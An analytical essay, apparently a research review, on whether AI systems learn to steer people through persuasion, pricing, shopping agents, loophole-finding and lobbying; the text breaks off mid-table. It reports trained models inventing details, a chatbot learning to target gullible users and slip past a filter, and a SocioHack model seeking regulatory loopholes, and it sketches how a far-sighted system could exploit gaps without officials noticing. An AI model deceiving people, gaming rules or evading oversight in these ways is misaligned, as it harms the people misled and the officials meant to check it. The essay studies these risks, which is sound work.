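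The models also probably didn't win by deceiving people. Llama with text feedback won about 6 more contests in every 100, while about 3 more of its pitches in every 1,000 contained misrepresentations. Even if each of those extra pitches turned an even contest into a certain win, they would account for less than 0.2 of the 6 extra wins per 100. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, the winning pitches must have appealed for other reasons, perhaps their tone or detail.

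Training may have favoured pitches with concrete details, including invented ones, as a side effect. After text feedback, one pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article gave it as at least 78. The higher figure seems unlikely to win more likes, so this looks more like carelessness than strategy. Any fine-tuning might make a model less careful, which could be tested by training a model on pitches picked at random. If its errors rose as much, competition would not be the cause.

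The populist speeches fit El and Zou's argument better. Before training, a speech described one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described him as standing up to the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. A speech like this could win votes because of its hostility. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI flagged the job as unsafe and declined it.

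### Simulated audiences and real people

El and Zou ran a limited test of their models on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama trained with text feedback and one from the untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for the simulated customers.

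Such close agreement is impressive, and it counters the suspicion that the model had only learned to exploit quirks of GPT-4o-mini. However, the test covered only one model and one task, and nobody spent any money. El and Zou ran no such test for the speeches or the posts, where Qwen's disinformation rose most. The test also measured only whether people preferred the trained model's descriptions, not whether a misleading one would have fooled them.

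The other results may not carry over to real people. The 20 personas have different biographies, but one model plays them all, so a preference for long posts, for example, would probably show up in all 20 votes. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built did much better when it was trained against a model fitted to records of real players. Neither El and Zou nor Williams and colleagues fitted their simulated audiences to records of the people those audiences were meant to represent.

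Language models can predict some human reactions well. El and Zou cite work by Hewitt and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4's forecasts of the effects in 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. But a simulated audience can be right about most ordinary messages and still be wrong about the ones that training selects. Training selects messages that score unusually well, and some of those will score well because of the simulation's mistakes.

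Simulated customers also never receive the product. A real buyer who orders a silicone case and gets a plastic one may send it back or leave an angry review. Training a model on sales minus returns would stop rewarding some lies, but it would still reward those that buyers can't check or don't discover until after the company has counted the sale.

Another concern is that Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users in their experiment to reward bad behaviour. The researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would do the same, which the GPT-4o episode makes more plausible. The chatbot also learned through training, not from those instructions, to read the notes for signs of gullibility and to get round the filter by disparaging a film festival. The simulation can't show how often real people would reward these tactics.

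Williams and colleagues cite a related study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human ratings can lead a model to mislead its raters about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier to mislead than these raters, because a chatbot knows more about its users. They did not test this on real users, because releasing one version after another and collecting ratings would have been costly and, in settings such as drug use, perhaps unethical.

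Real audiences also remember earlier interactions. El and Zou's personas have no memory of previous comparisons, and Williams and colleagues' users take part in at most two exchanges, so neither experiment could reward a model for changing someone who would come back a month later. A shop or a political campaign deals with many of the same people repeatedly, and could train a model on what they do over a whole year.

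## Shoppers as a channel: prices, rewards and AI buyers

Software can influence shoppers by setting prices and choosing discounts, and shoppers can influence sellers by rewarding some with purchases and punishing others by buying elsewhere. These purchases count as training only if they change what sellers do. Changing sellers' behavior this way may get easier as people hand more of their shopping to AI agents, which browse and buy for them.

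### Instacart's price tests

In September 2025, volunteers using Instacart, a US grocery ordering service, added the same items from the same shop to their carts at the same time. Three non-profit organisations, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, ran five of these sessions, covering three Safeway shops and two Target shops. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent in usable screenshots. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports that about 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13 per cent and reached 23 per cent. One Safeway in Washington offered a dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79.

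Whole baskets differed in price by about 7 per cent, which the report converts into $1,200 a year for a household of four. Going by the published totals, 7 per cent is roughly the gap between the group of shoppers charged the least and the group charged the most. A household would lose $1,200 only if it were always in the highest-priced group instead of the lowest, so most would have lost much less.

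The investigators looked for a link between customers' profiles and the prices they saw and did not find one, although *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI* (Kundu, 2025) reported that prices varied with the customer's profile. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart made only small differences that could easily have been chance. Shoppers instead fell into groups. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups whose members saw the same price for every item. This fits Instacart's account that it assigned customers to test groups at random, although a study of 193 people spread over five shops could miss a small effect of income.

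Instacart told the investigators that ten retailers were running limited, short-term tests. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large the charge should be.

The investigators published their findings on 9 December. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately, but denied that the tests had ever used personal data or responded to supply and demand. Its partners can still test promotions and discounts on customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

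Reuters reported on 17 December that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Instacart, though the agency wouldn't confirm it. In January 2026 New York's attorney general demanded details of the tests and warned Instacart that it might be breaking the state's law on disclosing personalised prices. Some Instacart pages did carry the notice required by this law, saying that an algorithm had used the customer's personal data. Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026) quotes the company explaining that it used details such as the delivery address to calculate fees and also offered some personalised incentives. In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices, but it has not found that any of them broke the law.

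### Measuring shoppers or changing them

Published descriptions of the technology suggest that it runs ordinary experiments automatically, rather than using reinforcement learning. Instacart's *Empowering world class brands and retailers* describes Eversight, the pricing software Instacart bought in 2022. The software moved prices up and down within limits the retailer set, and AI designed, ran and evaluated the experiments. The company says shoppers "are not aware" they are taking part.

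Eversight's patent filing for physical shops, *Systems and methods for price testing and optimization*, describes software that collects sales records and corrects them for factors such as the weather. The software then uses generalized linear models, a standard statistical tool, to estimate how strongly sales respond to prices, and takes account of the retailer's constraints. The 2023 version of the filing uses machine learning for these estimates. Finally, according to VentureBeat's *Eversight uses AI to optimize pricing in brick and mortar stores*, if a group of shops sells significantly more at a new price, the software suggests making that price permanent. The system could also have used reinforcement learning, but the price differences can be explained without it.

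Retailers run these experiments because past sales are a poor guide to how shoppers respond to prices. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, analysed 389,890 random prices in 82 supermarkets and compared them with ordinary price changes in 34 others. The ordinary changes were not enough to recover the true elasticities. (Elasticity is the percentage change in sales that follows a 1 per cent change in price.)

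Elasticity also helps to separate a system that adapts to shoppers from one that steers them. If elasticity is the same at every price, the most profitable price for a single product is

price = cost × e / (e − 1)

where e is the size of the elasticity. A product that costs the shop $3 should sell for $4 if e is 4, and for $4.50 if e is 3. A system that measures e and applies the formula is taking shoppers as they are. Steering would mean bringing e down from 4 to 3, perhaps by getting people out of the habit of comparing prices.

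The volunteers saw something closer to that at Safeway. In one session, everyone could buy a bottle of Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some people and as much as $5.59 for others. The investigators couldn't tell why. If this was a test, it measured how much more ketchup people buy when the same price looks like a better bargain, and a retailer that kept the winning version would be choosing it for its effect on shoppers' judgement. Even so, the effect only has to last until the person pays, so short tests like this don't detect changes in shoppers that benefit the retailer months later.

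### Discounts and pay that respond to people

A system that chooses discounts can learn more about people than one that sets a single price, because it can make different offers to different shoppers. Many such systems could use a bandit, a kind of learner between an ordinary experiment and full reinforcement learning. A common version, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each coupon. It draws a number at random from each range, sends the coupon with the highest number, and narrows that coupon's range after seeing the response. Over time, it sends good coupons more often but still occasionally tries doubtful ones. But a basic bandit treats each offer as a separate problem, so it can't take into account the value of changing the shopper.

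Eversight sells grocery manufacturers software that learns which offers to make. According to Eversight's *What's New*, the software compares how much shoppers engage with offers that differ in discount, artwork, quantity and wording, then uses machine learning to generate new offers that should do better. The company credits its promotions product with results including revenue growth of 10 to 25 per cent and a 2 to 5 per cent increase in profitability. These are the vendor's own claims, and they don't show how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

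Eversight warns in its patent filing that frequent discounts can make shoppers give more weight to price and become reluctant to pay full price. It criticizes existing methods for not tracking these long-term effects.

An invented example shows how a short-sighted system could miss this. Suppose a shop makes $2 whenever a customer buys coffee at full price, which the customer does in 40 per cent of weeks, for an average of $0.80 a week. A coupon for 80 cents off cuts the profit per sale to $1.20 but raises the chance of a purchase to 70 per cent. That brings in $0.84 a week, so the system sends coupons. After some months the customer is used to them, and buys in 60 per cent of weeks with a coupon but only 20 per cent without. The shop now makes $0.72 a week with coupons, less than it made before it started sending them. A new test would still favour the coupon, because the shop would make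 only $0.40 a week without it, and the coupon would look far more valuable than it did at the start.

The system has changed the customer in a lasting way, but the shop earns less than if it had never sent a coupon. Because the change lowered the reward, this isn't steering in the sense used here. It does show that shoppers' habits can last long enough to matter, and that a system can entrench a habit without anything in its data revealing the mistake.

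Pay for gig workers raises a similar problem. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that the FTC's orders also cover how ride-hailing and delivery companies calculate pay. The agency says that offers to drivers may depend on opaque formulas, which might use a driver's record of accepting earlier offers. If a system did pay less to drivers who accept low offers, each low offer a driver accepted would lead it to offer that driver less. Drivers who worked this out would have a reason to turn down jobs they would otherwise take, and could raise their own pay by doing so. Whichever side adapted faster would then be shaping the other's behavior.

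### How purchases discipline sellers

Businesses have long used purchases to control how their own staff behave. In mystery shopping, a company pays people to pose as customers and report on what happens, and it may tie a manager's bonus to the reports. Staff can't tell which customer is the inspector, so a few visits can affect how they treat everyone. A boycott is more open, because buyers usually announce what would bring them back.

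The Instacart investigation was mystery shopping by outsiders, and it gives a rough idea of what such shopping can achieve. Thirteen days after publication, the company ended the practice that the shoppers had caught, which it had defended in its reply to the investigators. It kept the closely related testing of discounts. The volunteers never completed a purchase, so they did not punish Instacart through lost sales. The pressure came from publicity. At least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC, a senator announced a bill, and the press reported a federal investigation. The threat of losing customers may also have been credible, because 72 per cent of recent Instacart users in a survey run by the investigators said they did not want the company to charge people different prices for any reason. Nobody can say how much the shoppers contributed on their own, because this is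 a single case and the company faced many pressures at once.

An AI system disciplining sellers quietly could not rely on publicity, and it would need to control a great many purchases.

### Etsy listings after ChatGPT

Some sellers already seem to be adapting their listings to the machines that read them. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that shifts what people do without removing options or altering incentives. Frey and Ethayarajh define a mecha-nudge as a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making things materially worse for people. Because the definition depends on effect rather than intent, a seller can create a mecha-nudge by accident or by copying a successful rival.

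Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini, a stand-in for ChatGPT, decide whether to select or pass over each listing. They then trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict these decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The amount by which the text improves the prediction is the listing's usable information, measured in bits:

usable information = log₂ p(decision, given the text) − log₂ p(decision, without the text)

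The sample was balanced so that half the decisions were selections. Without the text, a model can therefore do no better than assign a selection a probability of one half, and perfect prediction from the text would score 1 bit.

Listings created before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 0.645 bits. Later ones averaged 0.143 bits more, about 40 per cent of the possible increase. This means the geometric average of the probability the model gave to the correct decision rose from about 78 to 86 per cent.

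The timing suggests a link with ChatGPT. Usable information was flat before ChatGPT's release, jumped soon after it and then gradually fell. It rose again from late 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search function that could read live listings. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* mentions that many people on Etsy's seller forums were debating how to write for automation.

Several checks count against simpler explanations. Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini reword the older listings without changing their facts. This added only 0.018 bits, so AI-written prose can't account for much of the rise. Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no detectable change over the same period. Adjusting for price, ratings and reviews reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. The effect was above average for electronics and absent in categories such as art and collectibles, where buyers tend to dislike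 signs of AI.

The data come from a single snapshot in November 2025, so they include only the older listings that were still on the site then, and these may differ from newer listings. But if old listings were removed gradually, the data should show a smooth trend, not a jump followed by a dip.

The measure captures how predictable the agent's decision is, not how likely the agent is to choose the product. The word "junk" makes decisions more predictable because the agent rejects such listings more reliably. Part of the rise could therefore come from listings that became easier to reject, which no seller would want.

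Evidence that sellers gain from the change is suggestive at best. Among listings created after ChatGPT's release, each additional bit of usable information was associated with 82 per cent more reviews, a rough proxy for sales. That figure fell to 15.5 per cent when Frey and Ethayarajh compared listings by the same seller and adjusted for the listings' age. At the lower rate, the average rise of 0.143 bits would correspond to only about 2 per cent more reviews. Among older listings that the agent would select, more usable information was associated with fewer reviews.

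Frey and Ethayarajh also asked people to choose among the listings and found a change of −0.015 bits, with an interval from −0.044 to 0.014. They conclude that the text has become more useful to machines but not to people. The human and machine figures are not fully comparable, because the human figure relies on people's own estimates of how well someone else could guess their choice, while the machine figure comes from a trained predictor.

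### What sways an AI shopper

In *Nudging Our Future*, an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, Shulman (2025) tested how sales tactics affect what an AI agent buys. The agent was Operator, an early OpenAI product that ran on GPT-4o and used a web browser by looking at the screen. Shulman built a small shop that sold four pencils with random prices and ratings, added a sales tactic to one of them, and told the agent to buy the best pencil. She ran the agent 201 times with each tactic.

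| Tactic | Effect on the odds that the agent bought the pencil |
|---|---|
| "Buy Now" button | Almost tripled |
| Sign that other shoppers favour it | More than doubled |
| Warning of low stock | No clear effect |

Ratings mattered most, and higher prices made the agent less likely to choose a product. Shulman's estimates imply that, for pencils costing between $10 and $20, a "Buy Now" button offset a price increase of about $2.60, and a sign of popularity offset an increase of about $1.50.

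She then gave two of the pencils the same price and the same high rating, and applied a tactic to one of them. The agent chose that pencil in 16 of 20 runs with each of the three tactics, including the low-stock warning that had made no difference before. A fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 20 tosses only about 0.6 per cent of the time. When two products are otherwise equal, a small cue may decide the choice. In a third experiment, signs of popularity sometimes led the agent to choose the more expensive of two pencils with the same rating.

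Some of this may have been reasonable. Shulman had told the agent to weigh any other information on display, and a product's popularity can be a fair sign of quality. A "Buy Now" button gives no information about quality, so its effect is harder to defend. The agent is old by current standards, and newer ones may respond differently. Frey and Ethayarajh cite experiments by Cherep and colleagues in which AI agents were more susceptible than people to nudges designed for people.

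### Whether AI buyers are training sellers

If enough customers send agents like this one, sellers who add "Buy Now" buttons will sell more, and others will copy them. The agents' purchases will then have changed what sellers do without any agent having learned to change it, much as flowers evolved to suit what bees can see without any bee learning to breed them. The changes on Etsy are of this kind, if ChatGPT caused them at all. Nothing in the study suggests that training rewarded a model for what sellers wrote, so the credit condition isn't met.

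The invented purchasing program from the start, which stops ordering from a supplier that haggles, would have to do something quite different. It would have to give up a good deal now in order to change the supplier's later behaviour. Suppose it places 1,000 orders a week with one supplier at $10 each. Moving them to a rival at $10.50 for four weeks costs $500 a week. If the supplier then cuts its price to $9.80 for good, the program saves $200 a week. With a weekly discount factor of γ, the punishment is worth it if

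500 × (1 − γ⁴) < 200 × γ⁴

which holds when γ is above about 0.92. A single household would never find this policy, because no supplier would notice the loss of one order. A boycott gets round the problem by persuading thousands of people to act together. A program that buys for thousands of households doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the supplier's managers need not know that they are dealing with a single buyer.

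So a company that runs a purchasing agent could look for steering in its records. An agent that seeks only the best current deal has no reason to turn that deal down. If the agent kept rejecting the best available offer when it came from a supplier that had recently haggled, and bought from that supplier again once the haggling stopped, the company should investigate. It would need to rule out poor service from those suppliers, which could produce the same pattern.

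As with recommenders, even a short-sighted agent might develop the habit of punishing suppliers if its owner chose between versions by their results over a whole year, but only if the versions bought from different suppliers. If they shared a supplier, both would get the lower price, but only the version that did the punishing would have borne the cost of those four weeks, so it would look worse.

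## Law and regulation as a channel

A system could benefit from the law by finding gaps in existing rules, or by influencing the people who make and apply them. Exploiting a gap usually isn't steering, because it can succeed without changing anybody. But the largest experiment in this area, which is about gaps, tests what a model learns when it is rewarded for results and the rules tighten every time it succeeds, and that matters for steering too.

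### Regulations as a scoring system

Researchers at King's College London, Fudan University and the Alan Turing Institute built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems that Clark describes in issue 460 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*. They started from the observation that a regulation looks a lot like a reward, because it defines measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and often leaves its purpose partly unstated.

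Of the 72 environments, 32 are historical, based on real rules in which people found loopholes that the authorities later closed. The rules cover matters such as insiders' share trading, bankruptcy, drug patents, airline tickets and credit card points. The team removed the later amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 environments are synthetic. GPT-5.1 wrote these from a human example, planting a loophole of one or two standard types in each, such as a threshold that people can stay just below. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, set in invented worlds. A hospital becomes a "restoration sanctum", but the points and the logic of the rules stay the same.

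The model in training was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It could see the background, its role and task, the list of what would earn or lose points, and the rules in force, but not the answer key or the hidden notes on what each action would lead to. In the airline environment, it earned a point for each dollar saved and fifty for a successful arrival. Its instructions were to score highly and did not mention loopholes.

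Training ran for ten rounds in each environment, and the model wrote six plans per round. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, acted as the simulator. It read each plan, picked out the actions the plan involved and used the hidden notes to estimate the results. In a separate step it added up the points. Training then compared each plan with the others from the same round:

advantage = the plan's score − the average score of the six plans

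Training made the model more likely to produce similar plans when the advantage was positive and less likely when it was negative. When a plan exploited a loophole, Gemini wrote a new rule to close it, and the rule applied from the next round on.

### How much the training added

Gemini scored the model's plans against the answer key. The trained model recovered 61.25 per cent of the historical loopholes, and 90.85 per cent of the strategies it found matched a real amendment. The other methods in the table did not change the model's weights and had the same limit of 60 plans.

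| Method | Historical (% recovered) | Synthetic (%) | Fictional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Sampling from the untrained model | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

The untrained model found more than half of the historical loopholes just by writing plans that aimed for a high score, and it did better than the trained model on the fictional set. The percentages are consistent with ten amendments per historical environment, or 320 in all. If so, training raised the number recovered from 172 to 196. If those 320 were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

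The team also ran five environments for 100 rounds. The highest-scoring airline plan came in the first round, before training had changed the model, so the model already had most of the ability. Training seems to have somewhat widened its search for loopholes as the obvious ones closed. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls the results "totally unsurprising" and sees the tasks as essentially capability tests.

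I was more surprised by how little the usual safeguards did. The model often refused when the team bluntly asked it to hack a system, but almost never when they asked it to maximise points, even though it then produced plans that sought loopholes. When asked to criticise its own loopholes, it flagged only 37 per cent of them as exploitative. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found in the end. A company that asks for lower costs could therefore get loopholes without intending to, which is the kind of hack Schneier had worried about most.

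### What the model may have read

Lawyers and journalists have written at length about many of the historical loopholes, so they were probably in the model's original training data. In the drug patent environment, for example, the model's plans prompted new rules in roughly the order of real reforms, from a 2003 law to a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and then measures that Congress has debated but not passed. The team offers this as a sign of novelty, but the unpassed bills are also public, so a model could have produced the same sequence from memory.

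The fictional set answers part of this objection. It uses invented institutions, such as a guild, that no one has written about, yet the trained model found about as many loopholes there as in the synthetic set, which uses realistic ones. The model evidently doesn't need to recognise the institution, but it may still recognise the type of loophole, because GPT-5.1 built both sets around ten patterns taken from the literature on badly designed rules.

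In the table, reinforcement learning beat every other method only on the historical set, where memory could help most, so the model may have been recalling known loopholes. The team instead suggests that real rules contain many interacting gaps, while each invented environment concentrates on one planted weakness, so a longer search gains little there. Both explanations fit the figures. A model trained only on the historical environments also beat models trained directly on the invented ones by more than 15 points, which supports a general skill, although that figure is inflated because it comes from the best of several saved versions. A cleaner test would use loopholes that people discovered after the model's training data ended.

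### Plans that nobody carried out

Another language model, Gemini, scored every plan in the experiment. People who checked a sample of 100 comparisons with the answer key agreed with Gemini on 93, which is reassuring, but the scoring favours plans that mention many things at once. One airline plan matched nine of the ten real amendments because it listed many ways to save money.

The simulator was less reliable at interpreting the plans. Two people checked 46 cases where it had recorded at least one action, and both judged the actions a fair reading of the plan in 34. The model might therefore have learned to exploit these misreadings rather than the rules. To test this, the team showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely above chance, and the team takes this as evidence that it was not gaming the simulator. I find this only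 mildly persuasive, because training can make a tactic more common without giving the model any ability to predict its score.

No real official, airline or court responded to these plans. A real tax office can reject an arrangement that obeys the letter of the law, and a real airline can ban a customer. Real rule-makers are also far slower than Gemini. In the long airline run, the model found 65 distinct loopholes and the simulated authorities added 54 new rules. Some of these rules blocked a plan's wording but not its mechanism, so the model could propose the same idea again in more respectable terms. In most of the five long runs, scores peaked early and then fell, which suggests that the later loopholes were worth less. Clark nevertheless expects an "institutional DDoS", a term borrowed from attacks that disable a website by sending it more requests than it can handle.

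### From gaps to people

SocioHack does not meet the conditions for steering. The reward depended on a simulated institution, and the plans never reached anyone. Training also scored each plan on its own, so the authorities' reaction in the next round did not affect a plan's score.

A system that gives weight to future rewards might behave differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exploiting a loophole openly earns 100 this year, after which officials notice and close it, while using it sparingly earns 15 a year and attracts no attention. A short-sighted system would take the 100, but a far-sighted one would compare 100 with 15 / (1 − γ), where γ is its discount factor, and use the loophole sparingly if γ is above 0.85. It would then be managing what officials notice, and its reward would depend on their failing to act. This is close to steering the officials, even though the system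 never communicates with them.

Writing to officials is the more obvious method. In *AI and Political Lobbying*, an early 2023 essay posted on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that targeting was a greater danger than flooding inboxes. An AI that understood political networks could identify the undecided committee member with the most influence over a bill and write to the right people. They also pointed out that lobbying depends on money and personal access, which people would still have to supply.

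The essay's later additions include an early experiment along these lines. A language model read summaries of bills before Congress and used a company's annual filing to judge whether each bill affected the company. It gave its reasons and confidence level, then drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. The procedure could automate a lobbyist's job, but the model could not learn to do the job better because there was no step for checking whether a letter worked.

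### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-documented recent case is from Southern California, where the board of the regional air pollution authority, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, voted in June 2025 on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The fees started at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater, and the district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the district normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that promotes its platform as AI-powered. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, as Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean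 Air Initiative*.

AI's contribution is less clear. CiviClick advertises an automatic message generator and "smart targeting ability", but its chief executive told the newspaper after publication that AI had not written the letters in this campaign. He said customers were using AI to write letters in other campaigns. He declined to explain how the company had produced the comments, citing confidentiality.

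It is also unclear how many of the comments were genuine. The district's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) treats all the comments as fake, but five replies are far too few to support that. CiviClick says it contacted over half a million people, so it needed at most about one in 25 to agree, which is plausible without any forgery. Still, three denials out of five are a bad sign, and the article describes ten Bay Area residents who disowned similar emails sent through another platform.

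People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. So did Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, though he took the credit in a sponsored article and stands to gain from the claim. He also said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. The margin was two votes, so a small influence could have decided the result, but nobody can separate the effect of the emails from that of everything else.

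### Whose opinion the letter gives

An August 2026 letter-writing campaign used an AI tool that changed what people were trying to say, according to a documentary producer's account in The Contrarian, *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* California's attorney general was suing to stop Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, and a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities offered to help residents write to him. The producer typed a sentence thanking him for trying to block the merger. The tool drafted a letter over her name that recalled a period of hardship she had never mentioned and urged him to drop his opposition.

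The founder of the company behind the tool says it helps people tell their real stories. Senders can review the draft first, but someone who reads quickly might well send it. The evidence is one person's account of one letter. Whoever commissioned the campaign seems to have chosen the conclusion in advance and used the software to supply the reasons, so this is influence that someone ordered.

People can forge public support without AI. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* describes a Bloomberg investigation of more than 12,000 comments sent to the US Labor Department in 2026 that favoured letting retirement savings go into private equity and cryptocurrency. Each comment followed one of five templates, down to the punctuation, and some bore the names of people who had died. Bloomberg does not appear to have alleged that anyone used AI. A language model could have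 varied the wording at almost no cost, which would have made the comments harder to spot.

Sending many comments may also achieve less than campaigners hope. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read and answer public comments, explain that the law on federal rule-making focuses on the substance of distinct arguments and does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Dockets with more than 100,000 comments are rare, and the few useful comments in them can get lost. A system that learned from federal agencies' decisions might therefore write one excellent technical objection instead of 20,000 letters. On a board with elected members, like the one in Southern California, the number of comments could matter more.

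### Why learning from votes and lawsuits is hard

A client chose the aim of each of these campaigns, and no published detail suggests that software adjusted its tactics in response to what officials did. Each campaign also sought only one decision, whereas the training reading would need repeated dealings with the same officials.

Scarce feedback is the main obstacle. To detect whether a tactic raises its success rate from 50 to 55 per cent, a campaign platform would need about 3,100 campaigns under the usual statistical standards, half of them using the tactic. A platform that served clients before every city council and state agency in the country might reach that number, but a single lobbying firm would not. Training on a simulated audience, as El and Zou did, would be much quicker but would carry over the simulation's mistakes.

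Courts are slower still, but many disputes settle long before a judgment, and a system could learn from the dollar amounts of the settlements. For example, a program could draft and file small claims and keep a share of the proceeds. If a weak claim asks for $2,000 and defending it costs $5,000, the defendant saves money by paying. The program would soon learn to pick such defendants, exploiting how they already behave.

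An AI that handles lawsuits would be steering defendants if it spent $30,000 taking a hopeless case to trial because 200 other defendants would then each pay $200 more to settle. The trial itself would lose money, but the larger settlements would leave the program $10,000 ahead. A program that scored each case separately would never choose such a trial, and one that handled only a few dozen cases could not recover the cost. An auditor should look for cases that the program pursued at a loss and check whether similar defendants later gave in more easily.

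### A simulated cure for wage theft

Researchers at the University of Texas have used reinforcement learning in the hope of changing behaviour to benefit workers. According to the IC² Institute's *New Research Uses AI Reinforcement Learning to Address Exploitation of Day Laborers* (2025), 66 per cent of day labourers in a 2019 survey said they had experienced wage theft. Few report it to anyone who could help, because they expect the process to take a long time and recover nothing. Matt Kammer-Kerwick's team began by interviewing labourers in Houston and Austin in 2016, but turned to simulation when continuing the fieldwork proved difficult.

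Kammer-Kerwick and Aldrich (2025), in *Reinforcement learning to develop policies for fair and productive employment*, used batch Q-learning, which learns from a stored collection of experiences. They ran one version in which only the simulated labourer learns and another in which the employer learns too. They varied the chance that a report of theft succeeds and found that a modest increase was enough for labourers to learn to report theft and for employers to learn not to steal.

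Invented numbers make it easier to see why a modest change could matter so much. Say a labourer is owed $100 and reporting costs $20 worth of time. Reporting pays only if it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. Below that, nobody reports and employers steal for free. Now suppose that an employer who loses a case must pay the $100 plus a $300 penalty. Once every theft leads to a report, stealing is worth

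100 − 400p

where p is the chance that a report succeeds. The gain disappears when p passes 25 per cent. Raising p from 15 to 30 per cent therefore changes the best choice for both sides. Real labourers may have other reasons to stay silent, such as fear of losing the next job, and the model can reflect those only if someone puts them in.

The experiment was a simulation in which learning software stood in for labourers and employers, and it never acted on real ones. The researchers chose the experiment's goal, and the National Science Foundation funded the work. They do not specify how a city should make reports more successful, although Kammer-Kerwick suggests that worker centres and public announcements could encourage people to file them.

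Software can also take the policy-maker's place. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used two levels of reinforcement learning to design economic policy for a simulated economy. Kammer-Kerwick and Aldrich describe a method that would observe a system, occasionally try new policies, and adapt them to the results. If a city ever used such a method on real employers, it would be openly rewarding software for changing what people do, and the choice of measure would matter a great deal. For example, cities mostly learn about wage theft from reports, so a system rewarded for reducing reports could succeed by making theft rarer or by lengthening the form so that fewer people report it.

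## Chatbots that persuade people to sign, give and vote

When a chatbot argues politics with members of the public, asking for their opinions before and after can show within ten minutes how well it persuaded them. For software that lobbies officials, the result of a single vote may take months. Researchers have now collected tens of thousands of these before-and-after results from real people and used them to train a system to persuade.

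### Rewarding replies that change opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants ended up about 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation.

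Training on these results is difficult because a change of opinion is measured only in the final survey, after several replies. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 finished conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how far the person's opinion would move. A model that scores another model's output like this is called a reward model. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. A question that changes nobody's mind could still be chosen if conversations containing such questions tended to end in agreement, so the credit condition holds within a single conversation.

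The reward model did all the learning, and the chatbot's own weights stayed as they were. A rough formula shows what this kind of selection can achieve. If the drafts' real effects and the predictions both follow bell curves, choosing the best of 12 raises the effect of a reply by about

gain = 1.63 × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' real effects and ρ is the correlation between predicted and real effects. With 20 drafts, the 1.63 becomes 1.87. Selection gains nothing if the drafts are all alike, which may be why it helped some models much more than others. It added 2.32 points with two open Llama models but only 0.63 with commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, whose replies Hackenburg and colleagues think may vary less. Still, it took the smaller Llama from about 6 points to 9, at least level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. That Llama is small enough to run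 on a good laptop, beyond the reach of any company's safeguards.

The table compares this method with two other changes to a model.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks Llama's replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
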